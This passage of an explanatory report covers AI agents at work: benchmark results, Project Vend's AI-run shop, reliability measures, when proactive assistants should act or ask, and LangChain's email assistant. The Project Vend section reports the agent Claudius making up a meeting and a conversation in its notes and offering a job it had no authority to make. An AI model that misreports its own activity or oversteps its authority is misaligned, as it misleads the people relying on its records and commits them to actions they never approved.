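| SWE-bench Multimodal | 31.72% | 31.33% | 34.43% | 25.34% (Agentless-Lite, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| The Agent Company, tasks fully completed | 26.29% | 30.86% | 33.14% | 24.00% (older OpenHands, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

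Soni and colleagues emphasize that their agent beat earlier published results by 1.3 points on GAIA and by 9.1 on each of the other benchmarks. But those earlier systems ran on different and mostly older models. On SWE-bench Multimodal, the unmodified OpenHands already beat the earlier record by more than six points, so the new tools can't explain most of that gain. GAIA's leaderboard also listed scores of up to 77% from systems whose makers had not published their code or methods.

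The first two columns of scores are the better test because only the harness differs between them. The new tools added 14 points on GAIA and 4.6 in the simulated company, and coding performance barely changed. So a coding agent can take on research and office tasks without getting worse at code. The agent also chose different tools for each benchmark without being told to. It mostly searched and browsed for GAIA, used the internal websites at the simulated company, and used the shell and file editor on the software faults, sometimes opening a page in the browser to check whether a repair looked right.

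Even a small choice like the search service made a considerable difference. On another set of GAIA questions, the agent solved 56.96% with one service and 64.24% with another, mainly because the better service returned summaries, so the agent often didn't need to open the page. That difference is several times larger than OpenHands-Versa's lead over OpenDeepResearch.

The models are from the first half of 2025 and newer ones would surely score higher, but the failures are instructive. One task was to find a drinks survey in the company's file storage and tell the HR manager which three drinks were most popular. The agent got stuck in a loop and never found the file. Another task was to copy every issue marked "In Progress" from one website to another, and the agent stopped after copying only some of them. It also stopped early when fixing software faults, sometimes without running the existing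 tests. A harness can require the agent to run those tests, as Hermes does. To catch the incomplete copying, however, someone would first have to write a check that counts the issues on both sites.

### Project Vend, a job without a verifier

For Project Vend in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Unlike The Agent Company, the project had no marking scheme. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and set the prices. It could search the web, write to suppliers and talk to customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

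This job has no equivalent of a failing test to reveal a mistake immediately. If Claudius quotes too low a price, the customer gladly accepts it, and the loss shows up later in the balance, mixed with the effects of every other decision.

Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which would have cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up costs. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% employee discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

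Keeping notes did not stop Claudius from making things up. Over a night and a morning, it reported a conversation with a person who didn't exist and told customers that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never taken place, and Claudius had no better record to check them against.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company and Andon Labs kept Claudius's job the same but changed its model, tools and instructions. They switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius software to track customers and orders, a proper browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. The stock list now always showed what each item had cost. The instructions required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before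 answering a customer's request for a new product. It still could not make purchases without a human.

They also added two agents. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise. Seymour Cash, the "CEO", set sales targets and was supposed to stop the giveaways.

The shop improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. Clothius also did well, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. The CEO was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credit, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to the CEO and Claudius running on the same model and sharing its blind spots. This is a reason to be cautious about using a second agent as a substitute for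 a verifier, at least when both agents run on the same model.

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept adjusting the setup, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. It also helped that customers grew tired of haggling. Most of the remaining failures came from people who were trying to cause them. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to make the offer, and the wage was below California's minimum.

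The visible cost price is the change that comes closest to a verifier, because software can check with simple arithmetic whether a price is below cost before any sale. It is harder to write a rule for whether a contract is legal or a refund is wise, and these were the decisions that still went wrong.

Andon Labs went on to larger businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that AI-run stores and cafes followed within a year. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a San Francisco shop with two human employees. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written itself,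 and someone had to remind it of the rules before the dismissal.

### Reliability as repeated success

A shop has to open every day, and the hotel has to reconcile its invoices every month. For such recurring work, the useful measure is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts, which researchers write as pass^k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this equals *p^k*. An agent with a 90% success rate therefore has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

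| Success rate per run | Eight runs without a failure | A year of weekly runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 66% | 7% |
| 99% | 92% | 59% |

Coding research often uses an opposite measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent and eight attempts, it is 1 − 0.1^8, or 99.999999%. Pass@k makes sense if a test suite can pick out an attempt that worked and discard the rest. Without a verifier, the user has no way to choose among eight reconciliations, and if the agent has already sent eight emails, the user can't discard the bad ones.

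Real attempts are not quite independent, and an average can hide this. Suppose an agent scores 90% on a set of ten tasks. It may fail each task one time in ten, in which case it has a 43% chance of completing a given task eight times in a row. Or it may always succeed on nine tasks and always fail the tenth, in which case it completes 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. The second agent is much easier to work with, because its user can learn which task not to give it. Telling the two apart requires running each task several times.

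*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) observes that most published results on agents still measure success in a single run. It cites τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with tools and simulated users, as evidence that systems that do well on one attempt can do far worse when they have to repeat the task. The studies in this section also rely on single runs. Soni and colleagues report the success rate for one attempt per task, so their scores cannot show whether an agent completes the same third of the tasks every time or a different third on each run. Similarly, Anthropic has not run the same shop twice under the same conditions, so a second Claudius might have refused the tungsten cubes and lost money on something else.

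### Specialized agents and fixed workflows

One response to unreliable agents is to give them fewer decisions to make. In a fixed workflow, software carries out the same steps in the same order and calls a model only for steps that need one, such as reading an invoice. Developers can test each step separately, and the cost of a run hardly varies. The step that reads invoices needs no access to the bank account, so a prompt injection hidden in an invoice could do less harm. A specialized agent has more freedom than a fixed workflow because it chooses its own steps, but it has only the tools and instructions for one kind of work.

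Some evidence supports this approach. Agentless-Lite, a simplified relative of the fixed-step coding system Agentless, solved 25.34% of SWE-bench Multimodal with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, solved 12.19% with the same model. The compulsory checks that helped Claudius were also a small fixed workflow within an agent's job, and Clothius was a specialist.

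Soni and colleagues reply that specialists fail as soon as a task needs something outside their specialty. The drinks survey required a website, a PDF and a chat message, and a coding agent without a browser couldn't start it. They also point to OWL-roleplaying, a team of agents with separate roles for planning, browsing and other work. It solved 58.18% of one set of GAIA questions but fully completed only 4% of the tasks at the simulated company, 29 points behind OpenHands-Versa. That comparison is unfair to OWL, which ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini while OpenHands-Versa ran on Claude Sonnet 4. An older version of OpenHands, a single coding agent running on GPT-4o, completed 8.6%, less than five points more than OWL.

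Product makers have mostly settled on using a general harness and specializing what goes into it. A Cowork plugin bundles instructions, connectors and subagents for one line of work, such as law or sales, while the underlying agent stays the same. This takes less work than building a new agent for each field, but the agent may not follow a plugin's instructions unless permission rules enforce them.

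The choice also needn't be permanent. Once the agent's two scripts in the invoice example work, the hotel can run them in April without any model. The agent then only has to handle what the scripts can't, such as a new supplier's layout or a payment with no match. Anthropic suggests something similar for its email agent, which can turn a user's request about incoming mail into code that runs whenever a message arrives. Such code can still be wrong, but a script that misreads one supplier's invoices will misread them the same way every month, so the bookkeeper has to find that mistake only once.

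## LookOut and LangChain's email assistant: when to act, ask or stay silent

An agent that starts unprompted has to estimate whether anybody wants its help before it acts, asks or stays silent, unlike the agent that reconciles the hotel's invoices at the bookkeeper's request. Researchers worked on this choice long before language models could do office work. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email in Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step.

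When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was high, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If the sender had written only "next week", LookOut opened that week and left the rest to the user, because Horvitz thought that a program should do less under uncertainty, but do it correctly.

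At lower probabilities, LookOut asked first. In one mode, an animated character appeared and asked aloud whether to make the appointment, and the user could answer "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut also waited a few seconds before offering anything. Horvitz had measured how long several users read a message before calling up the scheduling tool themselves, and found that the delay rose with message length and then levelled off.

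### The expected-utility rule

LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number, here from 0 to 1, that measures how good an outcome is for the user. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Horvitz begins with two options, acting and staying silent. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help, *a* the harm done by acting when the user doesn't want it, and *b* the harm done by staying silent when the user does. Acting is better when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). This threshold is 0.5 if both mistakes are equally harmful, and 0.9 if acting when help is unwanted is nine times as harmful as staying silent when it is wanted.

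He then adds the option of asking. His paper shows this case in a graph without numbers, so the utilities below are only an illustration.

| Option | Help wanted | Help not wanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Stay silent | 0.3 | 1 | 1 − 0.7*p* |

The values for asking assume that the user answers and the program then does the right thing. Doing the right thing is worth 1, and the interruption subtracts 0.2 if the user wanted help or 0.3 if they didn't.

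Silence and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.7*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, or *p* = 0.375. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1*p* = *p*, or *p* ≈ 0.78. The program should therefore stay silent when *p* is below 0.375, ask when it is between 0.375 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78.

Now suppose the user is busy and a question costs 0.2 more, so that asking is worth only 0.5 + 0.1*p*.

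| *p* | Silence | Ask | Act | Ask, user busy | Best option | Best option, user busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.52 | Silence | Silence |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Ask | Silence |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.56 | Ask | Act |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.57 | Ask | Act |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.59 | Act | Act |

Asking is now never the best option, because it subtracts about 0.44 and an answer adds at most 0.41. The gain from an answer is largest at a *p* of about 0.59, where acting and silence are each worth 0.59 and knowing what the user wants would raise this to 1. Above that *p*, the rule has the program act without asking. At *p* = 0.7, the program would ask a user with time to spare, but it acts for a busy user despite a 30% chance that the action is unwanted.

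Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is also worse for someone who is concentrating on another task. If it is 0.2 worse too, asking becomes the best option again, but only at probabilities between 0.625 and about 0.636. Above that range, the program still acts without asking.

Such mistakes did little harm in LookOut because it opened a window with an unsaved appointment. The same calculation is more dangerous in an agent that can send email or pay invoices.

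### Permission as a constraint

One possible remedy is a penalty for acting without permission. With a penalty of 0.3, the program acts unasked for the busy user only above about 0.89, and with a penalty of 0.5 it never does. But a large enough benefit can outweigh any fixed penalty. For example, a supplier's discount that ends today might raise the value of a wanted action from 1 to 1.5. If nothing else changes, the program then acts unasked above about 0.71, even with the penalty of 0.5.

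This is why Tang and colleagues treat authorization as a fixed constraint rather than a penalty. Their model removes forbidden actions before comparing the values of the rest. Each authorization on record has an expiry date, and only a verified event, such as the user's consent or its withdrawal, can change the record. The model also removes authorized actions whose probability of a severe loss exceeds a set limit.

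In the busy case at *p* = 0.7, the program can no longer act without authorization. Asking is worth 0.57 and silence 0.51, so it asks, despite the high penalty for asking. When *p* is below 0.625, it stays silent.

An agent with a fixed constraint will sometimes miss a discount that the user would have wanted. The user can reduce these losses by authorizing some actions in advance, such as purchases of up to €200 from known suppliers.

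Tang and colleagues treat interruptions, questions and lost privacy as drawbacks that a benefit can outweigh. A user or an institution can also set a limit on each of them over time. One way to stay within a limit is to subtract a penalty from the value of every interruption and raise it until the expected total fits. A manager who tolerates about five questions a day would then get roughly the five most important ones.

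### The value of waiting

The simple rule treats silence as final, but in practice the agent can look again in ten minutes. Take the busy user at *p* = 0.6, where acting is worth 0.6 and silence 0.58. Suppose the next message will show for certain whether the user needs help, and that slightly late help is worth 0.9. If the agent waits, it has a 60% chance of giving late help and a 40% chance of rightly staying silent. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, far more than acting now.

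Tang and colleagues include this by scoring each option, including silence, as the value of its immediate result plus the value of the best decisions that can follow it. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later results count. Questions also gain value when their answers allow better decisions. If no answer could change what the agent does next, the question provides no useful information.

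Their model is a constrained version of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe repeated choices made without seeing the whole situation. The agent can't directly observe the user's goals, present needs or willingness to be interrupted, so it assigns probabilities to them and updates these after every new message and reaction from the user. Tang and colleagues use the model to analyse agents and do not claim that existing products solve it.

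The model also shows why a fixed threshold on *p* can fail. Two emails may be equally likely to need a reply, but if the agent has a good draft for one and a poor draft for the other, only the good draft may be worth an interruption.

### One email through LangChain's assistant

The email assistant that Chase released in January 2025 relies on a language model, the user's written guidelines and a few fixed approvals, rather than explicit utilities. Suppose the hotel's manager uses it. At 9:05 on a Friday, a tour operator asks by email for twelve rooms for three nights in May and proposes a call on Tuesday.

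The open-source version of LangChain's *Executive AI Assistant* (2025) runs a scheduled job that checks for new mail. In *agents from scratch*, a simpler version that LangChain wrote for a course, the job runs every ten minutes by default and collects unread mail from the past hour. Larger organizations can have events start the agent directly. Red Hat's *Architecting Cloud-Native Ambient Agents* (2026) proposes that agents subscribe to streams of events instead of checking for changes on a schedule.

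The 9:10 job finds the tour operator's message and passes it to a model for triage. In LangChain's *How to hire and communicate with an AI Email Assistant*, the assistant can ignore an email, notify the user about it or try to draft a response. The user describes in plain language which emails belong in each group. The manager might have told the assistant to ignore newsletters, notify her about contracts and draft replies to booking requests. The model chooses to draft a reply to the tour operator.

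This assistant marks an email as read when it ignores it, so ignoring an email isn't quite the same as staying silent. If the model had wrongly ignored the tour operator's email, the manager would have lost the usual sign that a message was waiting.

Once the agent is working on an email, Chase describes three ways for it to involve the user.

- It can notify the user of something important that it isn't allowed to deal with. Chase's example is a document that needs his electronic signature. The manager might hear about the tour operator's contract in this way.
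- It can ask a question when it lacks information. Chase's assistant can't know whether he wants to attend a conference unless he has told it. Here it might ask whether the hotel gives groups a discount.
- It can submit an action for review. It drafts a reply with a price, and the manager approves the draft, changes it or tells the agent how to change it.

LookOut asked the user at medium probabilities and acted without asking at high ones. LangChain's assistant, by contrast, always needs approval to send an email or finalize a calendar event, however clear the case seems. This review step is a simple version of the fixed constraint that Tang and colleagues describe.

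### An inbox for pending decisions

LangChain first had its agents contact people through Slack, since everyone at the company already used it. But unanswered notifications piled up and were easy to lose track of. Slack also offered few ways to respond except by typing a message.

The company then built a separate page, modelled on an email inbox and a customer support system, that lists everything waiting for a decision. Each entry in LangChain's *Agent Inbox* (2024) has the name of the proposed action, its details and, usually, some background. For the tour operator, the details would be the draft reply and the background would be the original email. The manager can accept the action, edit it, write a response to the agent or ignore the request. The developer chooses which of these options to allow, and might let her edit a payment request but not accept it unchanged. LangChain's current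 tools offer similar options and let the user reject an action with feedback.

In early 2025, the inbox sorted entries only by time, so an urgent booking could sit between two trivial questions. Approval also protects the manager only if she reads each request, and people who get many may stop reading them.

### Pausing for days and resuming

The manager has left for the weekend by the time the draft is ready. When a background subagent requests an action that needs approval, the coding agents described earlier refuse it, because nobody may be there to answer. An email assistant can instead wait for an answer if it saves its state.

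When an agent asks for input, LangGraph, LangChain's software for building agents, saves the current state as a checkpoint and waits indefinitely, according to LangChain's documentation. If an agent asks a manager to approve a draft on Friday, a database can hold the state over the weekend, along with an ID for the conversation. When the manager approves the draft on Monday, LangGraph uses this ID to load the state and continue. With a new ID, the agent would start with an empty state.

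The hotel's bookings may have changed in the meantime. LangChain advises developers to have the agent recheck prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before it changes anything. If the hotel had twelve free rooms on Friday and only nine on Monday, the agent should write a new draft instead of sending the approved offer. It should then ask the manager again, because the manager approved a different message.

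### How one email goes out twice

The job in LangChain's course code runs every ten minutes but looks back over an hour, so about six runs can find the same unread email. A comment marks where the code should check for emails it has already processed, but the check is missing. Suppose the manager had still been at her desk on Friday and had approved the reply in the Agent Inbox at 9:15. If the tour operator's message is still marked as unread in Gmail, the 9:20 run finds it again and the agent drafts a second reply. The manager may approve this one too, thinking the first never went out. Without review, the agent would send the second reply automatically.

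The course's documentation describes a filter that skips a message if it is no longer the latest in its conversation. This would prevent most such repeats, but the script that fetches the mail doesn't apply the filter.

A more reliable fix is to record each email's ID before starting a run, in a database that rejects duplicate IDs. Then only one job can start work on an email, even if two jobs overlap. The job should also skip any email whose ID is already recorded. LangChain's fuller assistant has a setting that controls whether it processes emails it has seen before.

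A resumed run can also repeat an action. LangGraph divides an agent's work into steps called nodes, and after a pause it restarts the current node from the beginning. If a node sends the tour operator an acknowledgement and then pauses for approval of the price, the tour operator gets a second acknowledgement when the manager approves the price on Monday. LangChain tells developers to place such actions after the pause or in a separate node. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on the company's forum, a developer complains that splitting nodes feels unnecessary and asks whether a node can detect that it is resuming. An internal setting seems to indicate this, but it also changes when LangGraph retries a failed step, so developers can't rely on it.

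The hardest case is a crash after the agent sends an email but before it saves that fact. After a restart, the saved state is the same as if the email had never been sent. The blog post *Durable Agent Workflows Need Idempotency Before They Need Checkpoints* describes the same problem with a refund and argues that no record on the agent's side can resolve it. If the agent records the email before sending it, a crash may mean that it is never sent, and if it records the email afterwards, a crash may mean that the tour operator gets it twice. Red Hat suggests rolling the agent back to an earlier checkpoint when something looks wrong, but this also risks sending the email twice, because it restores the agent's state without recalling the email.

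The usual solution is to make the action idempotent, which means that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a booking's status to "quoted" is idempotent, but sending an email is not. The agent can approximate this by putting a unique reference in each email and searching the sent mail for it before trying again. It should wait a little before searching, since Gmail's search can miss very recent messages, as LangChain warns in its course. Some payment services handle this better by accepting a reference with each request and ignoring any repeats.

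### Where the probabilities and utilities come from

The main weakness of the expected-utility rule is that somebody has to supply the numbers. LookOut's probability was comparatively easy to learn because it concerned one narrow goal. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved the message as relevant and could later train on it. It could learn this way even when it stayed silent, because people who needed the calendar opened it themselves. In manual mode, LookOut could show a red check mark whenever it would have stepped in, so users could judge its estimates before letting it act.

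A general-purpose agent gets no such signal for much of what it might do. If it decides not to warn the manager that the laundry has raised its prices, she doesn't know to react, and the agent never learns that she would have wanted the warning. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback. The agent sees whether people accept its suggestions, but when it stays silent it can't observe whether they needed help. If developers train it to maximize acceptance, it will favour moments when people easily say yes and may overlook people who would have benefited at other times.

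A language model can produce a probability on request, but the rule works only if that number is calibrated, meaning that users want help in about 80% of the cases where the model gives 0.8. If they want it in only 60% of those cases, the agent in the original example acts, which is worth 0.60, when asking would be worth 0.76.

Utilities are even harder to set. LookOut came with default values, which users could replace, or they could set the thresholds for asking and acting directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold implies utilities even if nobody writes them down. Someone who has a program act above a probability of 0.9, and otherwise stay silent, implicitly treats an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a missed one. At 0.8, it is four times as bad. Few people could say which ratio is right for them, but in the worked example, lowering the utility of asking by 0.2 was enough to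 rule it out.

With LangChain's written guidelines, the user doesn't have to choose numbers, but the model has to make the same trade-off. For example, an instruction to draft replies to booking requests doesn't specify how sure the model must be that an email is a booking request. Chase expects feedback to help, since the agent can learn about the user's preferences from each approval or edit. A newer LangChain template, *Executive Assistant*, remembers across sessions which senders are important and what to ignore. But the user can't correct the assistant for wrongly ignoring an email if she never notices the mistake.

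*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of research on this timing problem, finds that the field has split in two. From 1999 to 2017, researchers carefully modelled the downsides of interrupting people but had no software that could make much use of the results. Those who have built capable agents since 2024 rarely cite the older work and consider only some of these downsides, such as false alarms or mental load.

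An points to health apps, which do learn when to intervene. At set moments, the app decides at random whether to send a prompt, and researchers then compare a validated outcome with and without the prompt, such as how much people walk in the next half hour. Randomizing also deals with selective feedback, because the researchers see what happens when the app stays silent. But An finds no comparable outcome for open-ended assistance, so developers have no validated reward to train an agent on. They could still run such an experiment on a narrow task. For instance, they could draft replies to a random half of the hotel's booking requests and time how long the manager spends on each request. The time saved would help to set the utility of a draft, but it would be little help in valuing a warning that the laundry has raised its prices.

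## Trials and benchmarks of unprompted help

Researchers have tested unprompted help mostly on programmers, because an assistant can follow their work in a code editor and tests can show whether its help worked.

### Two experiments with students

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a chat assistant that monitors a code editor and offers suggestions, such as a bug fix or a missing test, without being asked. In their trial, 65 students each wrote code for 20 minutes with this assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot, in random order.

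Each student got one of three versions of the assistant. The basic version showed three suggestions after the student had been idle for five seconds, then waited at least 20 seconds before showing more. It also responded immediately if the student's program failed. The second version could preview how a suggestion would change the code. The third, a persistent version, waited only five seconds between rounds and showed five suggestions at a time.

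| Version | Gain in test cases passed, compared with the chatbot | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.0% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three gains are statistically significant. The persistent version helped students about as much as the one with previews, but its users often found it distracting, and fewer than half preferred it to the chatbot. It had less guidance on what to suggest, so timing may not be the only reason for these reactions.

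The comparison is seriously flawed as a test of initiative because only the proactive assistant could see the student's code. One student called the chatbot "pretty useless" because it lacked context. A chatbot with access to the code might have achieved part of the same gain without interrupting anyone.

Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, came closer to isolating the effect of initiative. They kept the model and its general instructions the same and changed how the agent behaved. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, using a different version of the agent for each. The first version only responded to requests. The second also sent messages and edited the code on its own initiative. The third did all of this, showed its own cursor and current activity in the editor, and attached its conversations to particular lines of code.

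Students needed about 35 seconds to interpret a response from the request-only agent, and just under 20 seconds with either proactive version. But they took about 17 minutes on average to finish a program, with no significant difference between versions. An experiment with 18 people could easily miss a modest difference, but dealing with interruptions may also have used up the time saved on each exchange.

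The students rated both proactive versions of the agent as more disruptive than the request-only version. On a seven-point scale, disruption averaged 1.6 for the request-only agent, 4.6 for the proactive agent without a visible cursor and 3.8 for the one with a visible cursor. The difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant, although eight students said that seeing the agent's cursor and activity helped them follow what it was doing.

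Half the students came to rely on the agent to write the code and acted more as reviewers. Some were happy with this and felt they were still directing the work. Six worried about relying on the agent too much and losing control, and one described "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the program. Others felt the code was less their own or that they understood it less. A 30-minute task is too short to show how much this matters, because the difficulty would come later, when someone has to change code that nobody fully understood.

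### Good and bad moments to interrupt

Pu and colleagues' agent intervened 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. The interventions worked well after a student had changed several lines or run the program, but badly when the agent took a pause in typing as a sign that the student had attention to spare. Students said they were often thinking hard during these pauses and wanted to ask for help themselves if they got stuck. Chen and colleagues had used such pauses to time their suggestions, and most of their students liked the result, so a pause seems to be an ambiguous signal.

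Disruptions also varied with the kind of work. Writing new code accounted for 38% of the students' exchanges with the agent and 18 of the disruptions. Debugging accounted for 26% of the exchanges but only four disruptions, probably because a failed program gives the student and the agent something definite to discuss.

Professional developers showed a similar pattern in their own work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 developers who used a proactive assistant for five working days in Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, which employs the two lead researchers. The assistant offered advice on code quality at three kinds of moment.

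- After a commit, developers opened 52% of its 155 offers.
- When a developer's request to the AI looked ambiguous, they opened 46% of 35 offers.
- When a developer had just declined an edit by the AI, they opened 31% of 39 offers and actively dismissed 62%. One developer compared these offers to advertising.

A commit marks the end of a piece of work, when a developer is ready to review it. Someone who has just rejected an edit usually has a clear idea of what to do next. In office work, the nearest equivalent of a commit may be sending a report or closing a customer's file, though none of these three studies tested this.

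Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion in conversations the assistant had started, compared with 101 seconds in conversations they had started themselves. The researchers interpret this as a sign of efficiency. But the measure leaves out suggestions that developers never used, and people may bring an assistant harder problems than the ones it raises unprompted. Two-thirds of the developers said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable.

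The number of active machines fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. On the machines that remained active, the share of offers that developers opened stayed stable, which Kuo and colleagues interpret as a sign of lasting usefulness. This is weak evidence, because the people most annoyed by the assistant would probably have stopped first. The study shows when developers were willing to look at a suggestion, but it had no comparison group without the assistant, so it cannot show whether the assistant improved their code.

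### From ProactiveBench to PARE-Bench

Trials with people are slow, so developers who want to compare many models can use benchmarks. A benchmark for proactive agents gives the agent a situation with an unstated need, then scores what the agent does.

Lu and colleagues introduced ProactiveBench, an early benchmark of unprompted help, in 2024. It contained 6,790 events from computer use on Windows, according to a comparison in *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The agent read descriptions of a user's activity and proposed tasks, and a model trained on people's decisions to accept or reject proposals judged them. Lu and colleagues reported an F1 score of 66.47%. F1 combines the share of an agent's proposals that are right with the share of real needs it finds.

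In ProactiveBench, the user's activity and the agent's proposals were only text. The agent never carried out its proposals, so the benchmark did not test whether it could complete them. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a simulated phone with working apps, on which one language model plays the user and another the assistant. Its benchmark, PARE-Bench, has 143 scenarios.

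In one example, a user has a half-finished shopping list and a roommate writes that the soap has run out. A good assistant would offer to add soap to the list. The assistant sees every action the user takes and the full text of incoming messages, and it can read data from all the apps. The simulated user sees only what a phone screen would show, such as the first words of an email, and has to move through the apps one screen at a time. At first the assistant can only read, wait or make a proposal. If the user accepts the proposal, the assistant gets the tools to carry it out.

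A language model drafted the scenarios and their hidden needs, and Nathani and colleagues checked them. During a test, GPT-5-mini simulates the user and accepts or rejects each proposal. Software then checks whether the assistant has achieved the goal. The researchers ran every scenario four times with each of seven models, five of which appear here.

| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Average success | Success in at least one of four runs | Success in all four runs |
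|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% | 64.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% | 60.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% | 57.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% | 35.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% | 7.7% | 0.7% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude succeeded equally often, but Claude made fewer proposals and the user accepted more of them. Qwen, a model small enough to run on a phone, often made the right proposal but failed to carry it out. Nathani and colleagues argue that an agent that watches everything a person does should run on that person's own device to protect their privacy, but the best small model they tested succeeded less than half as often as the top models.

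Claude succeeded in all four runs in 18% of scenarios and in at least one of the four in 61%. If every run had the same independent 42% chance of success, those figures would be 3% and 89%, so its failures clustered in particular scenarios.

### π-Bench and HALO

*π-Bench* (2026) tests personal assistants on 100 tasks for five fictional users from different fields, and a task can depend on what happened in an earlier session. The simulated users make incomplete requests, and the agent has to infer what they left unsaid from earlier conversations and files. The benchmark scores this inference separately from the completeness of the finished work, and the nine models tested did not do equally well at both. Access to earlier conversations helped agents find unstated intentions and ask fewer avoidable questions. Because the user has already requested something, *π-Bench* is a weaker test of an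 agent's judgment about whether to speak up at all.

Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, had people judge the agents instead. They created 50 fictional people, each with email, a calendar, chats, contacts, a wallet, a database and a set of files. Each person has eight scenarios, two for each of four kinds of need:

- a dependency, where something is missing that a future activity requires
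- a blockage, where a current activity can't continue
- a risk of harm that has not yet happened
- an opportunity that the person could miss without suffering a loss.

Suppose the calendar shows a trip. The agent might check the database to see which supplies are missing and a file to see who may approve purchases. It might then be right to remind the person to buy supplies but wrong to buy them itself. Each scenario has four to six events, and the researchers can stop it after any of them, including when help would come too early or too late. The agent receives the events so far, looks up whatever it chooses, and either responds once or does nothing.

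Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. They decided whether each was acceptable and, if not, whether the agent had acted too early, too late, too little or too much. They could also accept silence as the right choice.

| Model | Did not intervene | Too early | Too much | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
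| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.6% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 56.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. Acting too early was almost three times as common as acting too late. The two best models also stayed silent most often. A comparison at 623 shared moments shows why this helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened much more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 6 percentage points from additional acceptable interventions but lost 21 points by speaking when silence would have been acceptable.

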